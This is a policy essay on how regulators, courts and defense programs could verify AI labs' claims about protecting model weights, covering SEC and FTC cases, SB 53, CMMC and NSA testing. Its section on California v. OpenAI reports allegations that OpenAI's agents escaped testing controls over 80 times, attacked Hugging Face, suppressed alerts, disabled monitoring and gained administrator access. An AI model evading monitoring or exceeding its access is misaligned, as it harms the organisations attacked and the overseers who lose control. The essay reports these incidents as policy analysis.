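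The ruling is limited evidence of how such a case would end, because the judge had to assume that the SEC's allegations were true and no trial tested them. In November 2025 the SEC agreed to drop the case permanently, but said its decision didn't necessarily reflect its position on any other case. Companies may reasonably conclude that the current SEC is less interested in suing over security statements, but a later SEC could bring such cases again. Investors can also sue regardless of what the SEC does, and SolarWinds' shareholders obtained a $26 million settlement.

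### What changes when a lab lists its shares

Private companies are liable for lying to investors. In 2018 the SEC charged Theranos, a private blood-testing company, with raising more than $700 million through false statements. A private AI lab would risk similar charges if it told investors that nobody could copy its model weights from a laptop when many employees could.

Listing shares would greatly increase the legal risk of making false security claims for a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Before it sells shares to the public, a company must file a registration statement describing its business and risks. Investors who lose money can sue over a material falsehood in that document without proving that the company knew it was false. Directors and the banks managing the sale are also liable, unless they investigated with reasonable care. The banks therefore have reason to check what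 a lab says about its security, and they can refuse to sell the shares if the lab won't answer their questions.

After listing, a company must also describe in each annual report how it manages cybersecurity risk. Shareholders can compare this description with later events, although many companies describe their processes in very similar language.

Investors' losses are a poor measure of the harm from stolen weights, because an undiscovered theft can't lower the share price.

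### The FTC and deceptive security promises

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers. It must show that a statement or omission was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that mattered to their choices. Unlike the government in a False Claims Act case, it doesn't have to prove that the company knew the truth.

In 2020 the FTC accused the video-calling company Zoom of advertising end-to-end encryption, which would have prevented even Zoom from listening to calls, while keeping keys that could unlock them. The FTC could challenge this claim without waiting for a breach because it concerned how the product worked. In 2025 the FTC accused the web-hosting company GoDaddy, which had suffered several breaches, of promising reasonable security while failing to monitor its systems properly or require adequate login checks.

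Both companies settled without paying a fine, because the FTC usually can't impose one for a first deception. But the FTC's orders required each company to run a security program and have an outside assessor examine it every two years. A company that breaks such an order can face large penalties.

This approach would be harder to apply to model weights. Chatbot users care whether strangers can read their conversations, but they may not care whether a foreign government copies the model. A case over a false claim about weights would be much stronger if the developer had used the claim to win customers, such as banks, that ask detailed questions about security.

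On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide investigation of AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigation allows the FTC to demand internal records and compare them with the companies' public statements, but it is not an accusation.

### California v. OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. Reuters called it the first state lawsuit over cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents, which included the attack on Hugging Face in July. No court has ruled on the allegations.

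California accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bars unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. OpenAI allegedly assured the public that it tested models under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI never put in place the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary.

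The second allegation may be easier to test, because whether OpenAI had the monitoring system is a factual question, while lawyers could argue about what "strict" means. OpenAI could reply that the framework described a plan and not the current state of its systems, but its own admissions make that reply harder. After the Hugging Face attack, the company acknowledged that it hadn't monitored its agents in ways its researchers considered important, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). In October it reported that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

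California's lawsuit against OpenAI is mostly about the danger the company's agents pose to others, but one allegation also bears on the theft of its model weights. The state alleges that agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure and obtained administrator-level access to critical systems, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If that is true, a human intruder might have been able to do the same, though it is unclear from the reported allegation whether those systems held weights.

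#### The 80 incidents

According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times" during testing. Bonta's press release says "at least 80". OpenAI reported these cases itself, and International Business Times UK points out that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. KPBS reports that the number is higher than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. This is good evidence that a legal demand can obtain information that voluntary disclosure did not.

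#### The dispute over subpoenas

Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 30 September and says the company "failed to substantially comply". According to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026), the complaint describes OpenAI's answers as "just a smattering" of public information, blog posts and redacted messages. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that the state believes OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about the incidents.

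OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to. He pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and said it had notified affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA. Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the questions and the answers. The lawsuit should help settle this, because a judge can order a company to hand over documents and penalize it if it refuses.

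Pusateri also objected that the state had singled out OpenAI for a problem that every major lab has found. This is a reasonable complaint about whom the state chose to sue, and it may bear on whether OpenAI's testing was unfair by the industry's standards. But it doesn't rebut the accusation of deception, because whether OpenAI's statements were true doesn't depend on whether its rivals had similar problems.

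#### What the state could win

California wants the court to order safer testing and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks penalties of up to $2,500 from each of the two named defendants for every violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the total would be at most $400,000. It could be much higher if the court counted misleading statements by how many people they reached. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 for each of about 242,000 violations.

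### False statements under the frontier-AI laws

California's SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead about whether they follow their published frameworks. The ban exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time.

This ban fits security claims better than consumer law does, because the state doesn't have to show that the claim mattered to a customer. A large developer can't avoid discussing security entirely, since its framework must describe how it protects unreleased model weights.

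The main weakness is that the penalties are low. California can seek at most $1 million per violation from a large developer. New York and Illinois, whose laws follow the same template, allow up to $3 million for violations after the first. With a 10 percent chance of exposure, a $1 million penalty costs a lying developer $100,000 on average, far less than the $30 million the claim was worth in the earlier example. A developer would probably worry more about the lawsuit's effect on customers and investors.

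### Vagueness, delay and silence

The SolarWinds ruling gives companies a reason to be vague. A company can safely say "We are committed to security" because the statement is so general, but saying "only 40 people can read the weights" could lead to a lawsuit if the number is really 400. Anthropic's statements about binary allowlisting and limits on outgoing data are specific enough to test, but its promise to be highly protected against "most" attempts at theft would be much harder to disprove. Regulators should therefore give more weight to precise claims, because inspectors can check them and companies take a greater legal risk by making them.

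Legal cases also take years. Georgia Tech settled nearly five years after its allegedly false security score. In May 2026 California sued the former 23andMe over a 2023 breach of genetic data, accusing it of promoting its security while ignoring warnings, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Sues 23andMe Over 2023 Breach of Millions' Data* (2026). The company had filed for bankruptcy 14 months earlier.

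Liability is hardest to impose when a developer says nothing about a security weakness. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a company's silence alone isn't fraud under the SEC's main rule against misleading statements. A company can still be liable for a half-truth, such as promoting its login checks without mentioning that they don't cover the servers holding the model weights. A cautious lawyer may therefore advise a developer to disclose less about its security overall.

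Withholding information is much riskier legally once an investigator has asked for it. In 2022 a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former head of security, of obstructing the FTC by hiding a breach while the agency was investigating the company's security. A regulator can use this by requiring developers to answer specific questions, such as where every copy of the weights is and who can read it, and by having a named executive sign the answers.

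## Defense-contractor clearance and certification

The US Defense Department can penalize companies for false statements about security, and it can refuse to do business with a company until someone has checked its security. It has two separate systems for these checks. A facility clearance lets a company handle classified information, while the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) covers sensitive unclassified information. An AI developer could pass both without anyone examining the servers that hold its commercial model weights.

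### Facility clearances

The Code of Federal Regulations sets the rules for facility clearances (32 CFR 117). The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) applies them to the Pentagon's contractors.

A company can apply for a clearance only if a government agency or a contractor that already has a clearance sponsors it, and the company must need classified information for particular work. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) then decides which managers need personal clearances. These include the most senior manager, the head of security and the person responsible for detecting insider threats. Other executives and directors can formally give up access to classified information instead.

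DCSA also examines whether foreign owners, directors, lenders or customers could influence the company. If a foreign investor holds a small share, a board resolution denying it access may be enough. A company under foreign control may have to hand most decisions to cleared American citizens whom the owner can't direct. Unlike most security audits, this review covers the risk that an investor could get secrets by pressuring managers instead of breaking in.

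Once it has a clearance, the company must inspect itself every year and report important changes, such as a new foreign shareholder. DCSA also reviews the company periodically and rates it superior, commendable, satisfactory, marginal or unsatisfactory. A company with serious failings can lose its clearance and the work that depends on it. That threat is severe for a weapons maker but much weaker for an AI lab that earns most of its money from commercial customers.

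A good rating is evidence that a company protects classified information well. But the government can generally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, so the clearance system normally doesn't cover weights that a lab trained for its own commercial use, though it would cover a version trained further on classified data.

Another obstacle is that AI labs recruit many researchers from abroad, while only US citizens can hold the necessary personal clearances, with rare exceptions. A lab can get around this by giving classified work to a small cleared team, but then the lab's clearance shows little about how the rest of the company operates.

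On 27 October 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, ordered a study of how commercial AI companies get access to classified networks, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks*. The study will cover requirements for physical facilities and whether several parts of the department could accept a single security approval. A common approval would save labs from repeating the same checks, but any mistake in it would affect every agency that relied on it.

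### How CMMC works

CMMC has three levels, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. The Pentagon chooses the level for each contract based on the information the contractor will handle. Level 2 is for controlled unclassified information, such as engineering drawings of military equipment.

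| Level | Information | Security requirements | Who assesses the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contract information not meant for the public | 15 basic ones | The company itself, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | The 110 in NIST's Special Publication 800-171 | The company itself or, if the information is defense-related, an accredited outside firm, every three years |
| 3 | Critical controlled unclassified information | The same 110, plus 24 designed to resist advanced, persistent attackers | A Pentagon assessment center, every three years |

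Assessors check 320 points across the 110 requirements. A company that falls slightly short at Level 2 can receive a conditional status, and the Pentagon's chief information officer gives it 180 days to fix what is missing.

At every level, a senior company official must affirm each year that the company still meets the requirements, or the company's status lapses. A false affirmation can lead to a claim under the False Claims Act.

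### Why self-assessment was not enough

The Pentagon has required contractors to apply the 110 requirements since 2016, but for years it mostly relied on them to report their own compliance. In 2019 its inspector general found that contractors did not consistently apply the requirements. Congress then told the department to create a common framework, and CMMC followed in 2020.

The Cyber AB (2026), the nonprofit that accredits CMMC's outside assessors, calls self-assessment a "failed methodology" and says that contractors had misreported their compliance. It has an obvious interest in this conclusion because its work depends on the use of outside assessors. Its account of its own experience is more persuasive. The Cyber AB had to meet the same 110 requirements, and it admits that its self-assessment was less rigorous than the practice and government assessments that followed. It points out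 that security staff who report a weakness to their bosses may seem to be reporting their own failure.

Court settlements provide examples of allegedly inaccurate scores, such as Georgia Tech's 98 out of 110. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) describes another settlement, reached with two aerospace contractors in November 2026. But these are allegations against companies that somebody chose to pursue, so they can't show how often scores are too high. A better test would have outside assessors score a random sample of contractors and compare the results with the contractors' self-reported scores. The Cyber AB's submission includes no such comparison.

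### The suspension of outside assessments

The Pentagon planned to introduce CMMC over three years. Self-assessments became a condition of new contracts on 10 November 2025. Outside assessments for Level 2 were due to follow on 10 November 2026 and Level 3 assessments in 2027, with every requirement in place in 2028.

On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended every phase of CMMC after the first. It said compliance costs were forcing innovative companies out of defense work, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements*, and gave a task force 60 days to review the program. In September contracting officers were instructed by memo to remove requirements for outside assessment. The task force has since outlined short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). But the suspension was still in effect on 18 November,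 when small contractors testified about it to Congress, as MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports.

Contractors must still meet the 110 requirements. Mondaq's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* stresses that only the independent certification has stopped. For now, the Pentagon is relying on contractors' self-assessments and some assessments by its own staff. This returns most contractors to roughly the arrangement the inspector general criticized in 2019.

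By August 2026, about 2,000 contractors had earned Level 2 certificates from outside assessors. That is about 1 percent of the Pentagon's roughly 200,000 contractors, although many of the others don't handle information that would require a certificate. The program had more than 110 assessment firms and 1,100 certified assessors.

Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, said that over half of the more than 1,100 responses it had received about the program supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). This is weak evidence about whether certification works, because the respondents included companies that would have to pay for it. Arrington (2026), who previously held Davies's job, argues instead in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* that this is the wrong time to loosen the standard.

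### What certification costs

The strongest complaint about CMMC is its cost to small companies. One firm with five employees told Congress that it had been quoted just under $200,000, or nearly $40,000 per employee, to prepare for a Level 2 assessment, pay the assessor and fix any problems.

The law firm Troutman (2026) cites estimates from the Small Business Administration that a small company's costs can reach about $593,800 with an outside assessment and $388,600 with a self-assessment. If the two groups of companies are otherwise similar, about two-thirds of the higher cost goes to security work and paperwork the company would have to do anyway. Ending outside assessments would save the other third, but the Pentagon would lose its independent check.

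Some of the spending also buys little security. The Cyber AB, which supports the program, says it wrote risk assessments to match the standard's language and the keywords assessors look for. It considers much of the required documentation out of proportion to its value. It says stronger login checks, limits on access, monitoring and prompt software updates reduced its risk the most. Assessors would learn more about a company's security effort if they gave those four measures more weight than the paperwork.

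As with audits, these costs matter much less for a frontier developer than for a small manufacturer, though a large lab would probably pay more because it has more systems to assess.

### Whether there are enough assessors

*Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) quotes experts who said the CMMC program needed thousands of assessment firms instead of about 100. GAO found that the Pentagon had not worked out what it would do if private assessors couldn't meet demand, and warned that frequent waivers could undermine the program's purpose.

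The number of assessors has grown from 633 in December 2025 to more than 1,100 by August. It might have grown faster if assessors didn't need government background checks, which take several months. The Cyber AB wants to replace these checks with commercial ones, because assessors rarely see sensitive information at Level 2. That argument would be weaker for an AI lab, where an assessor might learn exactly how the company protects its weights.

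ISI Defense's *CMMC Bottleneck*, a page by a company that advises contractors, instead attributes the delay to contractors, saying that assessors were using less than 10 percent of their capacity because few companies were ready. It puts that capacity at 1,496 assessments a month, which looks optimistic because each assessment needs at least three certified assessors, so 1,100 assessors would each have to take part in about four a month. Both sides may still be right, because assessors could have little work while certification is optional and far too much once it becomes compulsory.

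A similar program for frontier AI would have few companies to assess, so it would need fewer assessors, but they would have to understand how a lab trains and runs its models.

### How well CMMC fits an AI lab

CMMC protects the government's information. According to GAO, the definition of controlled unclassified information excludes information that a company keeps in its own systems, unless it came from a federal agency or was created for one. The weights of a commercial model will usually fit that exclusion.

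A lab working for the Pentagon could put the government's documents in a separate part of its network and have only that part assessed. This is a sensible way to protect the documents, and the Cyber AB did it for its own certification. But the certificate would then not cover the machines holding the model weights, just as a SOC 2 report can leave them out.

Extending the assessment to the weights would only partly help. The 110 requirements include many useful controls, such as encrypting stored information, limiting access and keeping logs, but they mainly suit files that a few people open occasionally. A popular model's weights sit in the memory of many processors at once while the model answers customers' questions, and encrypting stored files does not protect them there. The standard also accepts either binary allowlisting, which Anthropic says it uses, or the much weaker method of blocking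 known unauthorized programs, and a certificate doesn't show which one a lab uses.

RAND's list of 262 controls is a better starting point than CMMC because RAND wrote it for model weights. Within CMMC, Level 3 suits a frontier lab better than Level 2 because its extra requirements address advanced attackers and include penetration testing at least once a year. But meeting Level 3 wouldn't show that a lab could stop a state's best operations.

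Certification could also slow research. If a certified company significantly changes its network, it must pay for another complete assessment, even if the change improves security. AI labs often add data centers and replace software, so they could need constant reassessment or put off useful repairs to avoid it. The Cyber AB proposes assessing only what has changed and relying more on continuous monitoring. This would suit AI labs well, as long as someone outside the company checks the monitoring.

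Many labs also rent computers from cloud companies. Cloud services that store controlled information for a defense contractor must meet the federal FedRAMP Moderate security standard or an equivalent. The Cyber AB says the rules for deciding which services qualify are confusing, and suggests accepting other evidence, such as a SOC 2 report.

### An AI security framework in the defense act

Congress addressed part of this gap in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), a section of the defense policy law enacted on 18 December 2025. It orders the Pentagon to create a security framework for the AI systems it acquires, and then to require the companies that develop, run, store or host those systems to follow it.

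The provision expressly covers model weights, source code, training data and details of the methods used to build a system. It arguably covers the weights on a lab's own servers as well as any copy the Pentagon uses, because the definition extends to every component involved in developing the system. A lab could reply that the act also calls for requirements "narrowly tailored" to the technology and to each company's role.

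The framework must match protection to the harm that theft or tampering could cause, and prioritize the most capable systems. Its strictest level must offer protection similar to that of national security systems, the government networks used for purposes such as intelligence and military command. This is far more demanding than meeting the 110 requirements. But the Pentagon must also weigh the benefits of security against how much it would slow AI development, and this duty gives labs a legal basis for arguing against expensive measures.

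The act directs the Pentagon to build the AI framework on existing ones, including CMMC, "to the maximum extent feasible". Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) puts this a little more strongly, saying that the Pentagon must add the framework to CMMC. Under the act's wording, the suspension of outside assessments doesn't cancel the AI framework, but it makes it less clear what the framework would build on. Congress required a progress report within 180 days, by mid-June 2026, but set no deadline for completing the framework.

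A companion provision, section 1512, concerns how the Pentagon secures its own AI. According to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, it required a report by 31 August 2026 on topics including commercial tools for protecting AI systems while they run. That work could help fill the gap left by rules designed for stored documents.

The advocacy group ARI, which lobbied for section 1513, argues in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* that the requirements will give suppliers a market incentive to protect their systems against threats such as model theft. This is plausible if a lab sells the Pentagon the same model it sells to everyone else, because protecting every copy well may be cheaper than running two security systems. The incentive is weaker for a lab that builds a separate military version or doesn't need the Pentagon's business. The incentive may also come too late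 for a lab's newest model, which the section doesn't cover until the Pentagon acquires it.

Section 1513 also leaves open who would check that labs comply. If the Pentagon followed its current approach to CMMC, most labs would assess themselves. Assessment by the Pentagon's own assessors, as CMMC plans for Level 3, would be much better for frontier labs. There are so few of these labs that the Cyber AB's objection to government assessment, that it is impractical for the whole defense industry, hardly applies.

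## Who can test defenses against state attackers

Assessors from the Pentagon or a private firm can check a lab's controls against a list, but finding out whether the lab could stop a foreign intelligence service requires attacking it much as that service would. Very few organizations can do this, and most government bodies that work with AI developers test the developers' models instead of their defenses.

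### Four requirements

A tester needs to know how the attacking state's intelligence service operates, which governments usually keep secret. It also needs staff nearly as skilled as the service's own, legal authority to break in, and the trust of both the lab that lets it in and the public that relies on the result.

A failed break-in is stronger evidence of a lab's security when the tester knows more of the attacker's methods. Suppose an intelligence service has ten ways into a lab, each with an independent 10 percent chance of working. The chance that the lab would stop all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. If a tester knows six of them, tries them all and fails, that chance rises to 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent, because four remain untried. If the tester knows nine and fails, it rises to 90 percent. Real methods aren't independent, and a lab that blocks six is probably better than average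 at blocking the rest.

A mock attack can simulate secret software flaws, which partly makes up for not knowing the real ones. But someone still has to decide how many flaws to assume and where, and intelligence agencies have the best evidence for that.

A security clearance makes a tester eligible to see government secrets, but agencies share those secrets only with people who need them for their work. A clearance also doesn't prove skill. If a cleared team breaks into a lab's systems using a classified method, it may not be allowed to explain the method to the engineers who have to fix the problem. A lab therefore needs some cleared staff of its own to benefit fully from such a test.

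### Testing a model and testing a lab

A test of a model measures what the model can do, such as finding flaws in software. The results help a regulator decide how much protection the model's weights need, but they don't show whether someone could steal the weights, which is what a test of the lab measures.

Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, outside assessors focused on models' abilities and tendencies and examined comparatively little of how developers manage risk as organizations. Most could use the models only as an ordinary customer would.

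In September 2025, OpenAI reported that a US government team had found two new flaws in its ChatGPT Agent product that could have let an attacker take over the computer the agent was working on. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. The findings are good evidence of the team's skill, but the flaws were in a product, and the team wasn't trying to reach OpenAI's model weights.

### The candidates

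| Body | Source of knowledge about state attackers | Main work on AI |
|---|---|---|
| NSA (US) | Its own spying and its defense of secret networks | Rating models' hacking abilities, security advice |
| CAISI (US) | Other agencies | Testing models |
| CISA (US) | Incidents at agencies and infrastructure companies | Guidance, defending federal networks |
| NCSC (UK) | Its parent intelligence agency and the incidents it handles | Security advice |
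| AI Security Institute (UK) | Other parts of government | Testing models |
| Private security firms | Breaches they investigate for clients | Testing networks for a fee |
| Nonprofit evaluators | Mostly public sources | Testing models and the systems that monitor them |

None of these bodies has a general legal power to attack an American lab's network without the lab's consent.

#### American agencies

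The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks into foreign networks and protects the US government's most sensitive ones, so it probably comes closest to having the knowledge and skill to test a lab's defenses against state attackers. It set up an AI Security Center in 2023. The agency keeps its staff numbers secret, so outsiders can't tell how many people it could spare for testing labs. It doesn't appear to have published an account of testing one.

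A bipartisan bill, the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, would have the center write a security playbook, according to FedScoop. PYMNTS reports that the playbook would cover insider threats, counterintelligence and the protection of model weights. The playbook would give the labs some of the NSA's knowledge, but it would not establish whether they used it.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has voluntary testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI (Hatheway, 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*). As of June 2026, Congress had never formally authorized the center. A draft House bill would authorize it and allow it $100 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

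CISA has the best public record of breaking into large organizations, including a federal agency that failed to notice its red team for months. But it lost about a third of its staff in 2025. In November 2026 Senate appropriators proposed giving it about $2.68 billion, including more than $60 million for hiring, according to MeriTalk. The proposal also includes at least $5 million for AI-enabled penetration tests and similar work, but that money is for helping civilian agencies, not AI labs.

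The three bodies already work together and have issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The practices deal with AI agents that get around their operators' controls, not with foreign spies. Two of the centers have new names in the document because a September order required agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

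#### British agencies

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is part of GCHQ, the country's electronic spying agency. It dealt with 204 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2025, so it sees many real attacks. The AI Security Institute, in a separate government department, has more than 100 technical staff and tests unreleased models. Together they have much of the knowledge and skill a test would need. Getting access is difficult because most frontier developers are American and might hesitate to let even a friendly foreign intelligence agency attack their networks.

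#### Private firms and nonprofits

Security companies learn about state attackers by investigating breaches, and many employ former intelligence officers. But a state can breach even a very skilled firm, as happened to FireEye when the SolarWinds attackers stole its testing tools. These firms also see only the attacks that somebody notices, and former officers can't freely use the secrets they learned in government.

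METR and similar nonprofits know more about AI than about espionage. As embedded evaluators, they have found flaws in the systems that monitor developers' AI agents. These findings could matter if a foreign intelligence service tried to turn a lab's AI agents against it, but that is only one of many ways to steal model weights. Hatheway says METR receives free computing credits from the labs it works with, so it isn't entirely independent of them.

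### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump gave the NSA a formal role in assessing AI models. His order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities". After consulting other officials, the NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

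Developers take part voluntarily. They can ask the government whether a model qualifies and let officials use it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom they can help choose. The order states that this section doesn't authorize compulsory licensing or approval of new models, although Tech Policy Press reports that some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI".

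The order barely addresses the labs' own security. Its policy statement mentions protecting intellectual property from theft by adversaries, but the benchmark measures what a model could do to other people's computers. The order's conditions on cybersecurity and insider risk apply to the government's access to a model. The NSA could therefore conclude that a model is extremely dangerous without learning who can copy it. The order also creates a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, which may help AI labs indirectly because they use much of the same software as everyone else.

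The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed three days later, addresses the problem more directly. It gave the NSA's AI Security Center and several departments 120 days, until 3 October, to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies". The partnerships may include threat intelligence, joint "AI red-team exercises", help with vetting staff and better security at data centers.

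Help with vetting could be especially valuable, because a lab has no good way to discover that a job applicant works for a foreign intelligence service. But the list is optional, so a partnership could amount to a few briefings. The memorandum also doesn't define the red-team exercises, so they could target models rather than the networks that hold them.

The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) described the June order as voluntary in form but said it builds "significant institutional architecture". A later law could use that architecture to test labs' defenses, since the officials involved will already have clearances and working relationships with the developers.

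### The American AI Security Act

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026 to make government reviews compulsory. According to MeriTalk, the bill would make developers open covered models to the NSA and tell it how they trained and safety-tested each one and how they plan to release it. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable once by another 30, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

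A developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. This would protect companies from endless delay, but an understaffed NSA would allow models to be released by default.

Like the June order, the bill, as MeriTalk describes it, covers models' abilities but not labs' defenses, so a developer could pass the review while keeping its weights on a poorly protected server. An amendment could close this gap by having the NSA also examine how the developer guards the weights. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends, though Gottheimer could reintroduce it.

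Gottheimer argues that outside testing organizations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. Testers without clearances can't fully imitate a foreign intelligence service, but the government decides who receives a clearance, so it could clear outside testers instead of doing the testing itself. Public agencies also have limited capacity.

Gottheimer has a stronger case for making tests compulsory, whoever carries them out. In a statement on the June order, he said that responsible companies had cooperated with the government after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, but "we cannot trust that that will always be the norm". A developer with weak defenses has the most reason to refuse a voluntary test.

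### Private auditors or the state

Brundage and colleagues want private organizations to do most of the auditing. They argue that governments struggle to hire and retain enough experts and can't keep pace with AI. They also worry about concentrating power in governments, which already write and enforce the rules and run national security policy. Under their plan, public authorities would still set minimum standards, accredit the auditors and punish negligent ones.

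AI experts are in short supply. Hatheway writes that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go directly to the private sector, which pays far more than universities can, and governments face the same competition. The shortage matters most for testing models, where the leading experts work in industry, and much less for breaking into networks, which the NSA has done for decades.

Those who favor state testers can point out that intelligence agencies may know things no private tester could. An agency may learn that a particular foreign service is trying to enter a particular lab, and through which supplier. It may even find stolen weights on the foreign service's computers, revealing a theft the lab never noticed. In a similar case in 2014, Dutch intelligence officers who had broken into a Russian hacking group's network watched the group attack the US government and warned the Americans, according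 to Dutch press reports in 2018.

The two positions are therefore largely compatible. Private teams can test whether a lab would stop criminals, and Brundage and colleagues themselves expect their highest level of assurance to need government help. The disagreement matters most for attacks by leading states, where testers need secret knowledge that skill can't replace.

The Energy Department is one alternative to the NSA. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed putting compulsory testing of AI models there, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department already guards nuclear weapons secrets and employs many scientists with security clearances, though it has less experience than the NSA of breaking into foreign networks.

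### Objections to intelligence agencies

An intelligence agency that discovers a software flaw can have it fixed or keep it secret for spying. The NSA kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years until someone stole the tool that exploited it. After the tool appeared online in April 2017, attackers used it in two of the most damaging cyberattacks in history, WannaCry and NotPetya. In January 2020, however, the NSA announced that it had reported another serious Windows flaw to Microsoft.

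A lab might reasonably fear that the NSA would leave it exposed to a flaw the agency wanted to keep. A law could require the NSA to tell the lab about every flaw it uses in a test, but the agency would then avoid using its best methods, making the test less realistic. Simulating secret flaws avoids this dilemma. Another remedy is to give the work to an agency that doesn't spy. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, is separate from the country's intelligence services, but it has less direct knowledge of how spies work as a result.

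A security review could also give the government improper influence over a company. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, a large customer for AI. NSPM-11 directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. One of those policies is that no supplier should be able to disable an AI system the military depends on. A lab disputing such terms might suspect that a harsh security finding was meant to pressure it.

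The opposite danger is that government agencies will be too lenient with the labs they test. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that the national security agencies rely on AI infrastructure they do not own. An agency that needs a model for its own work has a reason to overlook weaknesses at the lab that makes it.

Testers inside a lab's network might also be able to read customers' conversations. The privacy group EPIC already distrusts the administration on civil liberties, writing in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that NSPM-11 pays them "lip service." A ban on touching customer data would help, as long as someone outside the agency could check that testers obeyed it.

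Secrecy makes all these concerns harder to settle. By early August, the White House had finished the testing framework required by the June order but kept it confidential, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say who took part. OpenAI's chief executive said the company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive", but this reveals almost nothing about what the reviewers found. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that secrecy also gives the government some freedom to widen or narrow its reviews without telling anyone.

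Foreign governments have even less reason to accept the NSA's word. In 2014 NIST withdrew a random number generator that the NSA had promoted, after leaked documents strengthened suspicions that it contained a back door. A European regulator might therefore discount a favorable NSA report on an American lab. Adding British testers would help only a little, because GCHQ and the NSA work closely together.

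### Cleared teams outside the agencies

A government can supply secret knowledge and let someone else carry out the test attack. Britain does something similar. Under the CHECK scheme, its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) approves private companies whose security-cleared staff test public-sector systems.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes a related arrangement for the June order. It objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. Under its proposal, federally funded research centers, which are independent organizations on long-term government contracts, would assess the models, and cleared federal officials would make the final decisions. Candidate centers include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and those run by MITRE and Carnegie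 Mellon University.

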